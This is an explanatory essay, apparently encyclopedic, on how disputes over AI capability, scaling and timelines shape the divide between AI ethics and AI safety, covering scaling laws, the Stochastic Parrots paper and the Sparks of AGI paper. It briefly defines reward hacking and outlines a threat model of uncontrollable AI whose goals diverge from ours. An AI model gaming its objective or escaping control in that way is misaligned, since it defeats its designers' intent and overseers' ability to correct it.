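# Disagreements over AI capabilities and progress in the split between AI ethics and AI safety

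## The two groups and how a belief about capability can set a priority

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy concerned with the harms that artificial intelligence causes or might cause. People in both fields want AI to benefit society and think that the companies building it take too little care. They disagree about which harms should come first. They also tend to disagree about what large AI models can do, how fast the models improve, and whether the models act as agents or remain tools. It is an open question how far these beliefs explain what each group calls urgent.

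AI ethics researchers focus on systems already in use. They study problems that include discrimination by automated decisions, the treatment of the workers who label training data, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI ethics researchers usually attribute a failure to a social system that carries older inequities into software.

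AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from advanced systems, including loss of human control. The field began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more intelligent than people could end human life. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers meant. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself largely on the safety side, calls the difference between the two fields "mostly one of emphasis" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

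Many people belong to both groups or to neither. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people within the same field. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The 51% is a generous count because the sorting relied on keywords, and a single term from the other field's list was enough to make an author "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that much safety research concerns ordinary unreliability, such as models that fail on data unlike their training data. Both fields also study opaque models and flaws in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare systems.

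### Language models, scaling and agents

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

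That stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of instructions carried out well, and reward it for giving answers that human raters prefer and for solving maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

Scaling means increasing a model's size, its data and the computation spent on it, expecting better performance. For most of the past decade it meant bigger pre-training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote using evidence published before December 2025, recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from computation at the time of use. For example, a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and one such model solved a riddle in the report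 that a model without those steps got wrong. So a person who predicted in 2021 that scaling would stall and another who says in 2026 that it has not may mean different things by "scaling".

A model on its own only returns text, images or sound. To make an agent, developers add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The user states a goal, and the model writes a plan and a first command. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The same model can answer a question in a chat window or spend hours changing files, and when it is changing files, a mistake may do damage before anyone has looked at it.

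A system's capability is what it can reliably do under stated conditions, regardless of whether it understands what it is doing. Capability is uneven across tasks: at the end of 2025, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. People could therefore use true examples to argue that these systems were brilliant or that they were stupid.

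### Four beliefs that people run together

"I think AI is overhyped" can express at least four different opinions, and they bear on priorities in different ways.

Whether language models understand anything, or really reason, is the most philosophical of the four. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who work on language and computing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Sceptics hold that such a model has learned the form of language without its meaning, a view that the metaphor of the "stochastic parrot" made famous. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a case that supports the sceptics. An early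 model called BERT came close to human scores on a test of matching arguments with supporting statements. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were clues to the correct answers. When they altered the test to remove those clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

There is also evidence on the other side. Keller and Eisenmann report work that traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and from there reached Austin, which looks like two steps of reasoning rather than a memorised phrase. The tracing method works only for some prompts, so it cannot show how common such reasoning is. Part of the disagreement is also about what "understanding" means. On an ability-based account, a machine understands if it performs well enough. On a model-based account, it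 also needs suitable internal representations of the world, so a machine could meet one standard but not the other.

Whether AI systems understand anything may matter less for priorities than the intensity of the debate suggests. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open the possibility that statistical correlations, at sufficient scale, produce abilities equivalent in practice to understanding. If so, someone can deny that a system understands anything and still fear what it does. That denial can even be a reason for alarm about how AI is used now, because a hospital or welfare office may trust a fluent system that doesn't understand the cases it handles.

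The belief that scaling leads to general ability is a separate one. In 2022 some researchers summed it up as "Scale is all you need", though Michael and colleagues found that language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed scaling could solve real-world problems. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers in a later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. The survey accompanied a panel that, according to The Decoder, worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers predate the systems of 2026. The answers also concern the methods of that time, so a respondent could choose "very unlikely" and still expect AGI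 within ten years from some other method.

People also disagree about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021, timelines to AI capable of transforming civilisation usually ran to decades. The most ambitious study of the period, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median of about thirty years. By 2024, many people in and around the leading companies spoke of less than ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not commit to a single forecast even to 2030, and considers it plausible that progress will slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically.

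A short timeline makes preparation more urgent, but the danger could be real even if the timeline is long. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, recount a 2016 exchange on this point. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, responded to Bostrom by arguing from survey data that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon.

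The last belief is about whether an AI system is a tool or an agent. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and that the clusters differed over how much AI safety matters. Although nobody disputes that "agents" in the engineering sense exist, people disagree over whether such software should be credited with goals and actions of its own, or whether everything it does remains an act of the people who build and use it.

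Häggström's case for taking human extinction seriously shows how loosely the four are connected. He needs three premises: that a machine far better than humans at the skills relevant to taking over the world is possible, that people could build it in the not-too-distant future, and that its goals may differ from ours unless its makers take care. None of these requires the machine to understand anything in the philosophical sense, and scaling is only one reason for accepting the second. Refuting the claim that models understand therefore leaves his argument intact, although showing that such a machine won't come soon would make it much less urgent. People can object to a hiring program that turns down women without taking a position on any of the four.

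### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Anna and Bilal have the same values. Both expect AI systems to do 100 units of harm in the ordinary course of the next ten years, through discrimination, surveillance and the like. Both think uncontrollable AI would do 1,000 units of harm if it arose. "Uncontrollable AI" here means, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Both also think a certain sum of money would remove a tenth of either harm. They differ only on the chance of uncontrollable AI within ten years, which Anna puts at 1% and Bilal at 50%.

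Carmen accepts Bilal's 50%, but she thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system. She therefore thinks that the money would remove only 1% of that danger, whereas laws and audits could remove half of the present harms.

| Invented figures | Anna | Bilal | Carmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of uncontrollable AI within ten years | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm from it (chance × 1,000) | 10 | 500 | 500 |
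| Harm averted by spending the money on it | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Harm averted by spending the money on present harms | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| What comes first | Present harms | Uncontrollable AI | Present harms |

Between Anna and Bilal the probability is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. On their assumptions the two causes tie at 10%, so evidence that moved Anna above that figure, or Bilal below it, should reverse that person's ranking. It is not a crux for Carmen, because even if she became certain that uncontrollable AI was coming, the money would avert only 10 units there, against 50 for present harms. No new model, however capable, would give her a reason to switch. A workable method of control might, because she would change her ranking if the money could remove more than a tenth of the danger.

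The result also depends on the figure of 1,000. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might use 100,000 instead, and then Anna's 1% is enough to put uncontrollable AI first. But Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that a person who believes society should help the worst off first is likely to work on fairness and social justice whatever she thinks about the more speculative dangers.

Experts' stated disagreements are as wide as the one in the example. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their probabilities of an AI catastrophe, which run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. These estimates differ slightly from the quantity in the example, because "catastrophe" covers several outcomes and the estimates do not share a ten-year limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that there is no standard method for producing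 them; each is a personal judgement about timelines, technical difficulty and much else.

It is harder to say whether people reason as Anna and Bilal do. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) supports the idea. It identifies the credence people give to out-of-control AI as arguably the main difference between the groups, and treats their quarrels over urgency, funding and regulation as consequences. But people's actual statements seldom separate the parts of this reasoning so clearly. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once said that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. That could be a belief about timing, but Prunkl and Whittlestone read it as closer to Carmen's doubt that anyone can work productively on such a problem yet. People may also settle on a priority first and find the matching belief afterwards.

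### Four questions for each dispute

Eight disputes between 2020 and 2026 offer some evidence, and the same four questions apply to each:

- What did people claim about the technology, and on what evidence?
- What did each side conclude about urgency?
- Did that conclusion depend on the claim?
- Did later evidence move anyone?

The third question is the difficult one, because hardly anyone publishes a threshold like Anna's 10%. The test is whether the person's argument for the priority would survive if the claim were false. Carmen's would survive without her 50%, and Bilal's would not. Later events provide a rough check. If someone bases a priority on a claim about capability and keeps the priority unchanged after the claim has failed, the priority probably did not depend on the claim.

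## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the case for scaling

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. A group at OpenAI had found that larger models predicted text better and that the improvement followed a simple formula, which was a reason to build even larger ones. But Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, asked with two co-authors whether the models were already too big.

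### A formula for prediction error

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared language models of many sizes by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be about 1.39 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 25%, and zero for one that always gave it 100%.

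They found that the loss falls as a power law when the model, its data or the computation grows. For the size of the model, the formula is:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant estimated from the measurements, and α is about 0.076. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. The cut is the same whether a model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from ten billion to a hundred billion, as long as data and computation also increase enough. A tenfold increase would lower a loss of 1.39 to about 1.16, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 31% instead of 25%.

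Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten million to one, and very few regularities in the study of language hold so widely. But each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by only a few per cent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and by the formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore both see the same curve as support for their views.

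Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to divide additional computation between a larger model and more text. They recommended using most of it to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, the model would be about 5.4 times as large and trained on slightly less than twice as much text. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, but it lasted only until 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model of 70 billion parameters on far more text than was usual. It outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, which had used the same amount of computation. Many language models of the period were therefore too big, in the narrow sense that a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better for the same computation.

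Researchers can't predict a particular ability from a forecast of loss alone. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could go from failing every sum to solving them all with barely any change in its average loss. The formula also has no term for arithmetic, translation or deceit, so nobody could use it to work out how large a model must be to do any of them.

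OpenAI's own arithmetic tests show how wide the gap can be. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the full version solved about 80%. The formula predicts an 18% drop in loss between those two sizes, as it does for any increase in size by the same factor.

### What GPT-3 could do from a few examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes testing the model without this extra training. The researchers gave the model its task in the prompt, without changing its weights. In a "zero-shot" test, the prompt contained an instruction but no examples, and in a "few-shot" test, it also included a handful of worked examples.

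*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces the main result, average accuracy across 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size, and rose faster in few-shot tests than in zero-shot ones. GPT-3 beat the best specially trained systems on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two well-known tests of language comprehension. Readers had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by people. OpenAI's researchers also listed datasets on which the model still struggled, and others where the method was in doubt because the training data, which covered so much of the web, might have included the test questions.

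According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that the model's capabilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue for models much larger than GPT-3. That expectation went beyond the scaling law, which was precise but covered only loss. The benchmark results measured abilities, but they were averages over tests that people had chosen, and there was no formula for predicting the next model's scores from them.

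Anyone who already feared uncontrollable AI could read both results as a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei co-wrote the scaling and GPT-3 papers, and he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with Kaplan, McCandlish and others, with safety as its stated purpose. In the invented example, a belief in scaling moves a person from Anna's 1% towards Bilal's 50%.

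### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had meanwhile argued in a 2020 article, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), that text alone would never teach a system to understand language. Weil, who profiled Bender for New York Magazine in 2023, calls the article "the octopus paper". Bender and Koller separate the form of language, the marks and sounds that anyone can observe, from its meaning, which links those forms to what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language. They illustrate the difference with a story.

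Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through a cable on the seabed. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen an island, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and after a long time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends.

The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, because A's remarks resemble earlier ones. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is and could not build the device. It replies with the kind of praise B gave earlier inventions, and A is satisfied.

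Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. No similar message has ever passed through the cable. The octopus cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so it cannot help A invent a defence.

The catapult and bear examples support different conclusions. In the catapult example, the conversation seems to succeed because A supplies the meaning. This is a claim about readers and could be true of any system that writes fluently. In the bear example, Bender and Koller make a claim about performance, that a system that has learned only form will fail in a new situation.

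Bender and Koller tried this on GPT-2, which answered the plea about the bear with nonsense and could not complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. The same year, GPT-3, a pure language model, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, which disproved the only part of their prediction that was specific enough to check.

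A defender of the octopus argument can answer that sums are an easy case, because arithmetic is itself a matter of form. Critics can object that the octopus is a poor stand-in for GPT-3, since it overheard two people chatting, whereas GPT-3's training text contained many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. The story therefore shows that a narrow sample of text is not enough, but not how much a system could make up for its lack of contact with the world by reading almost everything people have written about it.

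### The dangers that the 2021 paper named

Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* in 2021. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethics team. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) recount reports that Google dismissed them both because the paper alarmed the company. Google said that Gebru had resigned.

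In a later lecture, Bender (2025) listed the dangers she and her co-authors had named. One can ask whether each danger would go away if someone proved that language models understand what they write.

Training and running large models takes a great deal of electricity, which contributes to climate change, and the people climate change harms most are often the last to benefit from the models. The 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper gives the example of the Maldives, which may lose most of their land to the sea while companies build ever larger models for English and none for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That figure covers all uses of data centres, so AI's share is smaller.

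The concern about financial cost also holds whether or not the models understand language. If only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, universities and small laboratories lose influence over what gets built.

The objections to the training data also apply whether or not a model understands language. Companies gathered so much text from the web that nobody could document what was in it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that a larger collection is not automatically more varied, because some people write far more online than others. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and the paper cited a survey which found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men. A model trained on such text learns the views that dominate it, including slurs and stereotypes, and may repeat them to people who had no part in writing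 them.

The last danger is that people mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compared a language model to a parrot because it works by "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper gave the example of a Palestinian man who posted a photograph in 2017 with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Because the Hebrew was fluent, the officers had no cue that anything had gone wrong.

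The argument about this danger depends on the claim about understanding, but less than the metaphor suggests. A system that understood the man's greeting would presumably not have made that mistake. Still, the argument needs only the weaker premise that fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. It also applies to a system that understands what it writes and deceives its reader.

The paper's warning about what would happen if people began to publish text that a model had produced by itself was also its boldest part at the time. Bender recalled in 2024 that she and her co-authors thought they were "on thin ice", because in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, the model helped to choose the most likely of several candidate sentences, but the information came from the speaker. ChatGPT made publishing model-written text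 common two years later. In 2023 the authors met for *Stochastic Parrots Day*, an event at DAIR, the institute Gebru had founded. The organisers listed an engineer's claim that chatbots were sentient among the harms that had occurred since the paper.

Most of the paper's priorities would therefore still stand if its most famous sentence were wrong. But beliefs about capability matter when someone weighs the models' benefits against their drawbacks. The same use of electricity is easier to accept if it powers a useful medical tool than if it powers a toy. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru still puts the environmental damage of data centres near the centre of her case and adds that the data centres are not really necessary. Someone who thought the models did valuable work could accept everything she says about the damage and still think the data centres are necessary.

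### Hateful captions in a small and a large dataset

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Abeba Birhane and colleagues tested the claim that scale makes data worse. They compared two public collections of captioned images from the web, LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en, which holds about 2 billion. They ran the captions through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The share of captions it flagged was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

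The larger collection was five times the size of the smaller one but contained about 5.6 times as many hateful captions. That contradicts the hope that hateful material gets diluted as a dataset grows. The evidence is limited, though, because an automatic detector makes mistakes, two collections are a small sample, and the collections date from different times, so size may not be the only difference between them.

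*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), a later study by Birhane and a different group of colleagues, tested 14 models trained on one collection or the other by giving them photographs of faces. Among the larger models, training on the larger collection raised the probability that a model would label a Black man a criminal by 65%, but among the smaller models it lowered that probability by 20%. Both studies concern models that match images with captions, and a text-only model might behave differently.

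### Replies from people who study language models

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, published a criticism of the Stochastic Parrots paper in January 2021. He argued that most of the harms it described had little to do with the size of models or datasets. A small model trained on prejudiced text is prejudiced too, and a small dataset can also lack documentation. He also objected that the authors took for granted that a model should reflect the world as it ought to be, when others might want it to reflect language as people use it.

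The first objection is right about some of the dangers and wrong about others. Energy use and expense do grow with size, and a dataset of billions of items is much harder to inspect than one of thousands. Goldberg has a stronger case on bias, and the mixed results of 2024 fit it quite well. None of this depends on whether language models understand language. Goldberg could have agreed with everything the Stochastic Parrots paper says about what the models are and still disagreed with it about whether to shrink them.

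Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued more broadly in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (first released in 2021) that researchers reacting to hype had begun to make misleading claims about how little language systems could do. For instance, he said, they would cite an old system's failure as evidence about current ones. The finding about BERT and the word "not" is easy to misuse in this way, because it was true of BERT but is weak evidence about later systems.

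Bowman warned that critics who understate what AI systems can do lose the credibility they need to fight present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, and leave society less prepared for more powerful systems. If he is right, ethics researchers have as much reason as safety researchers to describe capabilities accurately.

The most direct challenge to the stochastic parrot argument came from researchers who looked inside the networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They then trained a second, simple program to identify which squares held which pieces from the model's internal activity, which it did with high accuracy. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's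 predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position.

The intervention is important because it showed that the model used its internal representation of the board to choose moves. An Othello board is small and governed by strict rules, and a model of it does not imply a model of illness or grief. But the experiment refutes the general argument that training on form can only yield knowledge of form. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas through Texas to Austin suggests that something similar happens at least sometimes in models trained on ordinary language.

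Others say the metaphor is outdated. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the metaphor described models fresh from pre-training, when further training for specific tasks was still new, and that today's chatbots are nothing like them.

### What Bender and Mitchell claim in 2026

Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the paper in 2026, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in a sentence-by-sentence reading of the parrot passage. The title of Mitchell's update, published in March, denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. This is compatible with the 2021 paper, which applied the phrase to language models and not to AI in general. A current chatbot combines a language model with search tools, filters and other software.

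Bender's position has changed little. In the June 2026 encyclopedia article, she accepts that the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than earlier chatbots, but holds that "at a fundamental level" they too only manipulate linguistic form. She attributes their success to the way people read. To make sense of a sentence, readers ask what its author must have been trying to convey, which requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do this by reflex even when there is none.

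Her example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would lose the illusion that the program understood them. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it.

In the 2024 interview, Bender also said that the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase never implied that models copy their training text word for word. It describes models when they generate text, not when they help a transcription program choose between sentences. Bender does not consider the phrase an insult to a machine, but she does consider it an insult when people apply it to each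 other, which is why she objected to a December 2022 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

In the encyclopedia article, Bender writes that the label "AI" makes separate, purpose-built systems seem like a single technology that can fold proteins, play chess, translate and answer any question. She is right that protein-folding systems and specialised chess programs are purpose-built, but her claim is hard to square with GPT-3, which translated, answered questions and did arithmetic with one set of weights and no training for the individual tasks. How general such models have become is a different argument, which Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* took up by setting Bender against the lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

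### Whether a test could count against the parrot

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the critique "philosophically undead" because it has been refuted on some readings and remains valid on others. That seems right, and some of the readings are much easier to test against evidence than others.

Bender has often said that language models get answers right by chance. In a November 2024 lecture, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock reply. Taken literally, this claim is easy to test, and it is false. If the answers were right by chance, accuracy would not improve with model size, but GPT-3's accuracy rose with size across 42 benchmarks.

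She may mean something more careful. In the interview she said that a model always works with "what's a likely next word", so even when its output is true, the process wasn't aimed at truth. That was a fair description of pre-training. It fits later models less well, because they are also trained on maths and coding problems, where the correctness of an answer directly affects the weights.

The 2021 paper also denies that a model's text rests on "any model of the world". The Othello experiment is evidence against this if a model of a board counts as a model of the world. Salvaggio is willing to say that a language model has a model of its own world, a closed system of text, but he distinguishes that world from ours. If a critic answers every such finding this way, no experiment on a system trained on text could be evidence against the paper's claim.

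He has more trouble with the paper's claim that the text isn't based on a model of the reader's state of mind. He points out that a whole industry tunes these systems to an imagined reader, for example by using people's ratings of a model's answers. He also thinks the parrot metaphor fits agents badly, and in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* he prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

The claim that a model has no intention to communicate is the hardest to test. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that "even the most flawless execution of a task" that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. No task score could then change their minds. This position is consistent, and many philosophers hold something like it. But because it fits every possible performance, nobody can use it to forecast what a system will be able to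 do next year.

In a footnote to the encyclopedia article, Bender calls it "quite suspect" that Bowman and others describe the source of the models' capabilities as mysterious. She argues that claims about capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of test questions and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right outputs better than chance. A detailed explanation of how a model solves a kind of problem would be such a theory, so she might accept it as evidence. The work on Othello and on Claude 3.5 Haiku has begun to provide such explanations, but it covers very little of what the models do.

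Yet this is a stricter standard than people apply elsewhere. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieved pain, and they were right to believe that it did. Bender's demand is reasonable when someone infers a general ability to reason from one set of questions, but not when someone says that a model can do a job it has done reliably thousands of times. Warnings about dangerous systems require only the second, more modest kind of claim.

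Bender told El Español in November (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that people who predict catastrophe from AI and people who predict salvation tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines exist or will exist soon. She called this story a fantasy that helps companies sell their products. In El País (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna both reject the idea that AI might cause an apocalypse.

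The priority here depends on a claim about capability, unlike with the five dangers. If machines of that power were close, the warnings would deserve attention even if they also helped sales. The claim that models lack understanding cannot settle the matter. The octopus understood nothing, but it was dangerous to A because it had taken over the only line of communication and A trusted it.

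## The "Sparks of AGI" paper and its divided reception

In March 2023, two years after the Stochastic Parrots paper, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper on OpenAI's new model, GPT-4. Bender and Koller had given GPT-2 a prompt about a bear attack to show how little a model learns from text alone. Bubeck's group tested what GPT-4 had learned and concluded that it had more general intelligence than earlier AI models.

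The group had early access because Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they spent six months with an unrestricted version before OpenAI fine-tuned the model for public release. The version they used worked only with text.

### How the group tested GPT-4

In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, the machine-learning theorist Bubeck explained why he did not trust the usual benchmarks. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, so the data might have included the test questions. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench tests to detect such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. He also thought the existing tests were too easy for GPT-4, and no answer key can properly score a film review or a conversation.

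The group therefore made up tasks it did not expect to find online, and questioned the model about its answers. "Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which described a "very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

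In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in scientific papers. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs. The group then deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. Bubeck took this as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn, since he was sure that nobody had put a unicorn drawn in TikZ online.

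Another test concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the test, Alice saves a photograph in a shared folder, and Bob moves it to a different folder without telling her. Asked where Alice would look for it, GPT-4 correctly named the original folder. Psychologists have long asked children similar questions. Bubeck said that on such questions he couldn't tell GPT-4 from an adult.

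GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. On the Amazon interview, it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned that a headline about hiring GPT-4 would be misleading, because interviewers assume a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, and GPT-4 had no memory from one session to the next.

GPT-4's results in arithmetic were mixed. On expressions such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, when it wrote down the intermediate steps, it was right every time with numbers up to 40 and 90% of the time with numbers up to 200. It did worse when it answered immediately. Bubeck attributed this to a lack of planning. For example, he would give GPT-4 a sum and ask which single digit to change to get a particular new result. A person would try out several changes before answering. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and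 then produced a justification for it, because the mistake had become part of the text it was continuing.

The group also admitted that GPT-4 invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. They said it could not learn a new concept permanently without retraining and had not produced new knowledge. Bubeck said that proving a theorem no human could prove would unambiguously demonstrate new knowledge.

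The paper used the word "sparks" to allow for these failures, and called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. In the interview, Bubeck accepted the label "lowercase" AGI and said that adding memory and learning would be enough for him to capitalize it. He did not require a system to handle every environment or act optimally, since people do neither. He also suggested that GPT-4's training data were so varied that the model could make sense of them only by becoming intelligent. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years finding out whether it was true.

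### The objections, and how far they reach

Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the version Bubeck's group had used. Anyone could put the same questions to the public GPT-4, but its extra training might explain why it passed or failed. The group conceded in the paper that its approach was "subjective and informal" and might fall short of scientific standards. The inability to repeat the tests is a serious objection to particular results, such as the interview scores, but a less serious one to the broad impression that GPT-4 could do many different things.

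The secrecy of the training data is a bigger problem for the paper. Bubeck rejected benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen them in training, but it might also have seen material like his tests. He could search the web for unicorns drawn in TikZ, but he had no access to OpenAI's training data. One of the paper's first examples is a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, in which only the rhyme was new because the proof is in many textbooks.

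The best available reply to the charge of memorization is to change a problem until no stored answer fits it, as the group did with the unicorn's horn. The group tried something similar by giving GPT-4 programming functions that worked in reverse, but GPT-4 used them as if they worked normally. This failure looks more like repeating learned patterns than general intelligence, and the group deserves credit for reporting it.

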